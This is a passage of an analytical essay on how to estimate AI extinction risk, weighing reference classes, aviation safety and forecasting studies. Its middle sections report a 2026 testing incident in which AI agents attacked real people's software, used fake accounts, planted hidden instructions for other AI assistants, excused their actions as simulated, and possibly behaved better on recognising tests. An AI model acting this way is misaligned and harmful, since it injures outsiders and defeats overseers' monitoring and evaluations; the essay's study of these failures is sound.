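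Alexander also says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has a similar weakness, because "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone immortal" and "AI will change very little" cannot all have a 50% chance when at most one can be true. But Alexander's own 33% estimate of extinction comes from thinking about AI, not from the rule. He is also right that Cowen's "distant possibility" needs an argument.

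People can also know something about a particular design without knowing how the technology will turn out in the long run. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* points out that engineers can predict that a certain nuclear reactor might melt down, even if nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to society.

Alexander's most useful reply to Cowen's history is a different history. An optimist can count a hundred major inventions since farming began, none of which killed humanity, and get a base rate of about 0%. A pessimist can count about a dozen occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, say that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, and get about 100%. Alexander offers the second figure only to show that Cowen's history is not the only one available. The data behind that figure are poor, since some of those species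 may have evolved into the next and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA.

### Numbers for the rival classes

Freitas-Groff, whose estimates from past inventions ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, also calculated what the rival classes imply about human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI's arrival.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
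| Known threats of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

Soon after humans arrived, 67% of genera (groups of related species) of large animals died out, or 50% if species are counted instead. The figure falls if other clever animals are included. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has driven anything extinct, so the average for a great ape is 50 ÷ 8, or about 6%. The average over roughly 450 species of primate is about 0.1%. So the risk estimated from the same extinctions could be 50% or 0.1%, depending on whether AI is more like humans or a typical primate.

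The class also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters made no difference. To compare 50 years of AI with 50 years of human history, Freitas-Groff assumed that AI would act faster than people and used estimates of computing power to convert one into the other. The choice of average also matters, because the geometric mean of these estimates is 0.5%, a thirteenth of the figure in the table.

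Freitas-Groff gives this class more weight than any other, but he notes that humans killed off other animals through hunting and disease, which may have no parallel in AI. He responds that these are ways for a species to expand without regard for its neighbours, as AI might. He leans slightly towards thinking the estimates are too low, since AI could surpass people by more than people surpass apes. On the other hand, people may get to design AI, whereas the animals that humans killed off had no influence over how humans developed.

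Known threats such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons are useful mainly as a reminder that killing every human being is very hard. Freitas-Groff notes that AI could be worse than an accident because it can act on purpose. An asteroid does not change course when people move into shelters. He also notes that AI might be a more speculative danger than the others, which would be a reason to estimate a lower risk.

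All these figures are for extinction alone. Freitas-Groff's classes give much higher numbers, from 5% to 60%, for the share of humanity's present resources that AI might come to control. He expects the total existential risk, which includes people permanently losing control of their future, to fall between the extinction and control figures.

### When the past is a guide

A reference class is informative when whatever caused the past outcomes is also at work in the new case, so reference classes can be compared without citing competing statistics. Suppose a town's tap water has been safe for 50 years because a treatment plant filters it. That record is excellent evidence about tomorrow's tap water but almost no evidence about a well dug yesterday on the edge of town, although both are "water in this town".

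Many past technologies turned out well because, like the teaspoon, they never had the power to do much harm, so their record is not evidence about powerful ones. Cars, electricity and medicines could do serious harm, and early versions often did. They improved largely through trial-and-error correction, in which people notice a technology's failures, survive them and fix the cause.

The same test applies to Alexander's class. Large animals died out partly because humans hunted them and took their land, and the animals could do nothing to change how humans behaved. Humans would be in a similar position if AI systems pursued aims that conflicted with ours and we could not correct them. The history of invention is therefore a reasonable guide to AI if people can find and fix its faults. Otherwise, the fate of these animals becomes more relevant, although losing control of AI would not have to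 end in extinction.

### How flying became safe

Commercial aviation is probably the best example of trial-and-error correction. Between 1968 and 1977, about one in 350,000 passengers who boarded a commercial flight was killed. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate was about one in 13.7 million, a 39-fold improvement.

Correction on this scale needs five things:

- people can see that something has failed
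- each failure does its damage in one place
- enough people and institutions survive to respond
- investigators can trace the failure to its cause
- engineers can repair the fault faster than it spreads

The Comet, the early jet whose crashes taught other manufacturers a lot, had all five. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The loss was obvious, and it harmed nobody outside the aircraft. Airlines grounded their Comets, then resumed flights in March after engineers had made many modifications without knowing the cause. In April another Comet broke up near Naples. This time the fleet stayed grounded while investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window. The cause was metal fatigue.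 Few Comets were in service, so grounding them all was practical.

Even a mature industry can be slow to learn. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and the type kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators around the world grounded it only after a second crash killed 157 people the following March.

People in aviation no longer have to wait for a crash to learn what is unsafe. Since 1976, for example, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which looks for patterns in the reports. This matters for AI because the best hope of correcting a fault that could cause a catastrophe is to learn from much smaller failures.

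### An AI near miss

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a near miss of its own while testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was tasked with retrieving a piece of protected data from a simulated network, but ended up attacking a real person.

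Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, and no known harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 19 cases to Mythos 5, in 43 runs.

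People did notice this failure. The activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. But unlike an airliner crash, an AI failure can go unnoticed for months until someone searches the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. One happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, because a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the relevant ones. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

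A model's own explanations can also hide a failure. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. For instance, it inferred that a maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They add that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model had written a justification for its actions.

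Each agent acted alone, so the damage would have been local in that sense, but a successful supply-chain attack spreads to everyone who installs the software. Copies of an AI model also share their faults more completely than aircraft do. Metal fatigue threatened every Comet, but it could not have broken all of them at the same time.

Some AI failures have already killed people. In 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. But after every AI failure so far, enough people and institutions have survived to respond. Nobody would survive extinction to respond to it, and nobody could reverse a permanent collapse. Optimists can reply that people can learn from less harmful incidents, like the one in July, before worse ones happen. This is their best argument, and it works if small failures have the same causes as large ones and happen first. Anthropic's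 *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant abilities and tendencies of its models "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, a fault could first appear in a system powerful enough to do enormous damage.

### Finding the cause

To learn why Mythos 5 attacked, AISI ran a test like the Comet tank test. An AI agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

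When the researchers added about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it attacked in every run even with 16 pieces. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

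This finding is valuable because it means that questioning a model is a poor way to check how it will act. But it does not identify the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models too strongly for finishing tasks, but say they lack the information about training to settle the question. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which is closer to a pilot's own account of a flight than to a flight recorder's measurements.

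### Did the repair work?

Some repairs were simple. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and by 1 October it had published an account of other security changes. Such measures can protect outsiders regardless of how a model behaves, much as grounding an aircraft protects passengers before anyone has found the defect.

It is harder to say whether anyone has repaired the models. AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

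| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic seems to have corrected Mythos 5's misbehaviour in later models, but those models were also much more likely to write that they might be taking a test of their alignment, that is, of whether they act as intended and respect their limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the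 change.

The low attack rates are weak evidence of better training, because models might also produce them by recognizing the test. Suppose better training would produce low rates 95% of the time and mere recognition of the test would produce them 90% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now give better training a probability of 51%. To learn more, researchers need tests that models cannot tell from real work, or good records of what models do outside tests.

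OpenAI's figures rise with each model, so whatever Anthropic fixed was still a problem elsewhere in the industry. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently in a real network. The result is still not reassuring, because the instructions put the targets off limits, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model says it is in a simulation.

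AI developers have one advantage in speed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace every copy at once, which nobody could do with asbestos, but it can't replace copies that other people have downloaded. LeCun expects developers to keep up by building countermeasures. But investigations take time, and AISI published this investigation almost three months after the incident, when it was already testing three newer Claude models.

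### Corrected, or just limited?

On 20 October 2026, three days before AISI published its findings on Anthropic's models, the nonprofit evaluator METR released a judgment on the company's models. In its August report, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) was low. It had previously called the risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

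In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions.

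An optimist can fairly cite this review as evidence that the models of mid-2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not as evidence that correction works. If models have done no serious harm because they lack the ability, their record is weak evidence of how more capable models will behave. In AISI's results, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. GPT-5.5's score of 0% may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. The newer Claude models, by contrast, mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

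If low risk depends on capability, how fast capability grows is crucial. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, considered whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Faster research could help engineers repair faults, but could also make each model obsolete before anyone has worked out what was wrong with it.

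### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case for keeping AI in the same class as earlier inventions. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by a critic, quotes a passage in which they reject visions of AI as "akin to a separate species", the comparison that Alexander offered Cowen.

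Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Evidence can count against the description and the prediction. The prescription depends on both, but also on how much risk and delay people should accept.

The prediction relies on how inventions spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, making products, and the diffusion of those products through society. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people and institutions change how they work. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products. Because each stage takes time,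 people have a chance to notice problems and respond.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A column in Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the claim. The columnist is "deeply sympathetic" to Narayanan and Kapoor but worries about the word "normal". One hospital is a small sample, and one would expect change to be slow in radiology because it is a licensed profession in which mistakes kill people.

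Narayanan and Kapoor later renamed their newsletter *Normal Tech* and clarified the thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarizes it as a claim about causes more than about the scale of AI's effects. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so individuals, companies and governments have many opportunities to intervene. Kapoor was still presenting the argument in early 2026, when Authors Alliance advertised a discussion of it (*Future Knowledge live recording*, 2026).

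The incidents of 2026 pose a problem for that claim. In all of them, models acted against outsiders during testing, before or apart from any ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is a form of deployment, whatever its operators call it. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim less reassuring, because the hospitals, regulators and cautious customers who slow a product's spread had no say in these tests. They would also have no say if a company used AI to speed up its own research, the possibility METR was examining.

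The thesis is therefore most convincing about how fast AI will change jobs and institutions, where the history of electricity is a relevant guide. It is less reassuring about a catastrophe that could begin inside a few companies.

### Who has to justify an exception?

Some sceptics think that critics of AI face too little scrutiny, because they answer every historical comparison by saying that AI is different. When told that rulers have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, the critics reply that a superintelligence would be cleverer than any rebel. When told that AI research needs chips and slow experiments, they reply that a smart enough system would find a way round that. The sceptics argue that these replies come from reflecting on the idea of intelligence, since nobody has observed a superintelligence. They conclude that critics who exempt AI from history are making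 a philosophical assumption, which no fact about existing systems could count against.

The sceptics add that this sort of philosophy is bad at prediction. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so people reasoning without empirical evidence about a machine that doesn't exist should expect to do worse. On this view, well-informed people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1% or 50% because they hold different assumptions.

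A common reply is that history is useful for answering only some questions about AI. It is a good guide to how quickly firms adopt new tools. But the fact that electricity and television did not automate all mental work is a poor reason to think AI won't, because AI has an obvious way of doing mental work and they did not. Careful reasoning, though unreliable, may be the best available method for judging whether people could control something more capable than themselves.

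The sceptics are right to object to the argument that "a smarter system would find a way", because it can be used to dismiss any evidence. A critic who relies on it should say which obstacle the system would overcome and how. But treating AI as an ordinary invention is also an assumption, because "technology" includes both hair clips and nerve gas, which share little that would help with forecasting.

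Part of this dispute is factual, because evidence can show whether the conditions for correction hold. If future models behave equally well whether or not they recognise a test, critics should worry less about hidden failures. Optimists should worry more if developers keep discovering serious incidents many months late. Both kinds of evidence could be gathered before anyone builds a superintelligence, though neither would settle how one would behave.

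## Do forecasters disagree about evidence or about values?

Some well-informed people put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and others put it at 25%. They might have different evidence, or draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some might also let their liking or dislike of the idea of powerful AI affect their estimates. To find out, researchers have asked people with opposing views to debate each other, analysed interviews with experts, and surveyed attitudes to technology in general.

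### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on a relevant subject or superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI.

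The two groups discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

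That may be right, but honest disagreement could produce much the same pattern. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2060 should make extreme forecasts only for the long run. Overestimating how much other people worry is a mistake about their opinions rather than about AI.

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also gave higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A gloomy temperament would explain this, but so would a belief that AI will help people make pathogens, which is a good reason to rate both AI and biological risks highly.

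### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. It used adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group was made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. People in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the 11 experts in the "concerned" group. *Risk Analysis* published a paper on the project in December 2025, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a much longer account.

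Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world's annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
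| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the gap. The sceptics agreed that AI would become powerful, but they expected it to take much longer to become far more capable than people in every relevant way, and they thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even then. They also doubted that AI would often develop goals that led to extinction, and were more confident that society would respond to danger.

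In the last forecast in the table, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. So their low estimate for 2100 came largely from expecting events to move slowly, and technological optimists who cite it cannot take it as a sign that the sceptics shared their confidence in technology's long-term effects.

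The sceptics did not seem to care less about extinction either. Many of them found their own numbers worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". But the project was not designed to detect differences in values. The researchers defined catastrophe in terms of population and output, which left little room for disagreement about what counts as one. Clara Collier's nature preserve scenario, in which AI keeps humanity comfortable but confined, would not count if population and output were high enough. Values could still affect the forecasts through wishful or fearful thinking, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave that possibility open.

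Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. That person, at least, revised a forecast because of historical evidence.

### What would change their minds?

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these had to have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar AI evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

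People can expect evidence to change their estimates only slightly and still take it into account. A sceptic might put the risk at 1% and think there is a 20% chance that such a finding will appear. If the finding would raise the estimate to 3.4% and its absence would lower it to 0.4%, the sceptic is taking the question seriously, even though neither result would bring the estimate anywhere near 20%.

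Another informative question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for example by hacking or trying to manipulate people. Mythos 5 did both during UK AISI's test in July 2026, but the question also requires the developer to respond in that way. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations would shift their views, and incidents like this are that kind of evidence.

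Both groups could therefore name observations that would change their estimates, which is one sign that a view depends on evidence. But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to barely change their forecasts, yet within weeks three of them changed their forecasts for roughly that reason.

They also disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower estimates of the risk. One question was how their estimates would change if, by 2030, AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on this, it was among the most alarming possibilities on the list. After they spent an hour on it, the median answer was that such events would lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 28.4% to 17%, presumably because governments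 would act. One person put the risk after two such disasters at 90%, and another put it at 6%. If people in the same camp can draw opposite conclusions from a disaster, more evidence may not bring the camps closer to agreement.

### Slow change or a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement came from beliefs not specifically about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, a comparison whose weaknesses were discussed earlier. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while the concerned thought it extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside something cleverer than themselves.

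When the sceptics cited technology's record, they mostly talked about how quickly people adopt it. A participant called Blake in the report said that people often predict an old technology will disappear, but "the old tech persists" because users are attached to it or have underestimated how useful it is. Another, Ash, said that people take longer than expected to adopt completely new technology. These are fair generalisations about adoption, but an AI system could do great harm before most people had adopted it.

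Blake also compared the concerned group's scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because they stored years as two digits. The computers mostly kept working, but organisations had spent years repairing their software, so citing Y2K as a false alarm has the same problem as citing the ozone layer.

On the other side, a participant called Wesley argued that reference classes are less useful for AI than they usually are in forecasting. Wesley added that because different classes suggest different priors, nobody should start out extremely confident. That seems right, and it counts against a starting estimate of 99% as well as one of 0.1%.

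The groups also broke the problem into steps differently. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. The concerned group listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of those, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 97%. Both calculations are valid, so the estimate depends on whether the steps are necessary and how much each one makes the next more likely. For example, if an AI system had already escaped human control, some of the later steps towards catastrophe would be much easier.

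Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the concerned forecasters gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that this had nothing to do with outlook, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point out that it never has. Another commenter agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. This commenter also suspected the concerned forecasters of bias, because being right would make them some of the most important people in history.

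Such a motive is possible, but it would not make the arguments false, and superforecasters also have reputations to protect. It would be more useful to check whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on subjects where they have no stake. If they do, the two groups differ in their general method. If they trust such arguments only about AI, the charge of bias is more serious.

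### How the early forecasts turned out

By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, which gives some evidence about whether the world changes as slowly as the sceptics thought. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the outcomes of four questions about AI's scores on three language-model tests and its performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

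Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the experts were not better at predicting technological progress in general. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

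Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Expecting the world to change slowly therefore worked well across these questions as a whole, but badly for AI. A sceptic whose low estimate depends on slow progress in AI should raise it after these results, but one who mainly thinks that killing eight billion people is very hard has less reason to do so.

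The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the results don't show whose extinction forecasts to trust. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI with general human-level ability exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

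### What podcast guests disagree about

Few experts will spend weeks arguing with an opponent for a study, but many have explained their views in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 491 long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, dating from April 2018 to March 2026. They used AI models to break down each guest's opinions about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. Two models did this independently, and a third produced the final version. Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196. This check covered only the extraction of arguments, not the models' later classification of disagreements.

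Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the models classified the two conclusions as impossible for one person to hold together. For conclusions about AI and human relationships, the figure was 26%, so in that debate the two sides were often talking about different things.

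For each real disagreement, the models looked for its roots, which are the differences that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. They sorted premises and roots into five types.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts to manipulate its user | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving | 10.7% | 25.7% |
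| Factual | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs for ever | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Controlling AI permanently amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" | about 5.5% | about 4% |

The last two columns show that forecasts caused more than twice as many disagreements as they would have if people had disagreed about every type of premise equally often, while facts caused about half as many. Optimists and pessimists mostly accepted the same facts about AI but disagreed about how it works and what will happen next. Only about one root in nine was a value judgment.

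The method can find disagreements about values when speakers express them. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued on the podcast that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits but preferred human company to AI, and the models classed every difference between them as evaluative. In the debate about relationships as a whole, value judgments made up 33% of disagreements and 26% of premises, but with so few speakers that difference could be chance.

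Optimists appealed to history most prominently when arguing about jobs, saying that new kinds of work had always replaced the old. On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues highlight the optimistic arguments that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon and that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. Neither argument depends on how past technologies turned out. The first is also a forecast that can become outdated, and some of the interviews are eight years old.

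### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that LeCun considers the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. On the podcast, LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developers can manage these risks by improving AI gradually. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence forever is impossible.

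One of LeCun's premises is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. He gives the example of an AI system that is very good at persuading people, which would have to get past each person's own AI assistant. That assistant would be at least as clever and would act like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

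Yampolskiy's reply would be that an existential catastrophe, unlike a hacking attack, gives no second chance. Koçak and colleagues identify three root disagreements between the two men:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many good AI systems could make the failures of a bad one recoverable
- whether the historical pattern of countermeasures covers risks from which nobody can recover

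The models classed the question about countermeasures as factual, but historical records alone can't settle it. Even if LeCun proved that a countermeasure had followed every earlier breakthrough, Yampolskiy could still deny that the pattern applies to AI, because they disagree about whether AI belongs in the same reference class as those technologies. The pattern is also less reassuring than it sounds, because countermeasures can arrive very late, as they did with leaded petrol.

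Yampolskiy relies on history too, comparing permanent control of AI to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, and assuming that nobody has ever done anything like it. That is a reasonable base rate for perfect software. But airliners fly safely with imperfect software, so the lack of a guarantee does not by itself justify a 99% estimate. Yampolskiy also needs to show that a fault is very likely to occur and would probably be fatal.

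### Values that people leave out

Koçak and colleagues say that LeCun and Yampolskiy do not disagree about values, because both consider extinction unacceptable. Yet LeCun concludes that the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy demands a permanent guarantee. Two people who both dread extinction can still disagree about how much safety is enough, which is partly a value judgment.

Speakers often leave value judgments unstated. The models classified 42.5% of evaluative premises as implicit, compared with about 9% of factual ones and 5% of forecasts. An obvious objection is that the study may have missed disagreements about values that nobody voiced.

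Koçak and colleagues reply that they infer missing premises from what a speaker must believe for the argument to make sense. This helps, but it recovers only the premises the argument needs. "Extinction would be terrible" is enough to complete most arguments about existential risk, but it doesn't reveal what chance of extinction the speaker would accept in return for curing cancer. They add that the adversarial collaboration, in which unstated values had weeks to emerge, also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts. This is weaker support than it looks, because the participants in that project were answering questions about probabilities.

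A deeper limitation is that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. An executive who wants to build AI for money or glory will still talk about countermeasures in an interview, and a critic who dislikes technology companies will still talk about losing control. Koçak and colleagues accept this and claim only to describe the reasoning people express. Their results are good evidence of where the public arguments conflict, but much weaker evidence of why people believe their conclusions.

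### Do attitudes to technology predict views of AI?

Surveys can look for influences that people do not mention. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to predict whether someone would call AI good or bad for humanity. The best single predictor was whether the person thought science and technology make the world better. It was among the ten most useful predictors in every country, at least in some versions of the analysis.

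Optimism about science and technology was far from decisive. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the researchers' full model could distinguish them correctly 77% of the time. Without the question about science and technology, it could still do so 75% of the time, using answers on topics such as education, trust and openness to immigration. As a group, people in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco were less optimistic about science and technology than people elsewhere, but those with an opinion on AI were the most favourable to it.

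"Good for humanity" is also not a probability. A person could think AI good on balance and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts measured beliefs more closely related to catastrophe. It found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts rated the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.4 among those who wanted AI better than the best human scientists to be built soon, and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Whether people could switch off such a system is a factual question, but the experts' answers varied with what they wanted.

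That correlation has at least three possible explanations. Believing that AI can be switched off may make people less inclined to delay it, strongly wanting AI may lead people to persuade themselves that the switch will work, or a person's job may affect both views. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, which would tend to attract people who were already worried.

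The survey also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety ideas. Field takes this as a reason to teach those ideas more clearly. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety. In addition, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median estimate rose by just 0.02 percentage points.

The link between attitudes to technology and views of AI is even harder to interpret. One person might study the history of technology, conclude that it usually turns out well, and apply that base rate to AI. Another might simply love new things. Both would tell a survey that technology improves the world and that AI is good, so the correlation cannot show whether their optimism comes from evidence or from a value commitment. Views of AI could also shape attitudes to technology, if people who use AI every day think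 of it when asked about technology in general.

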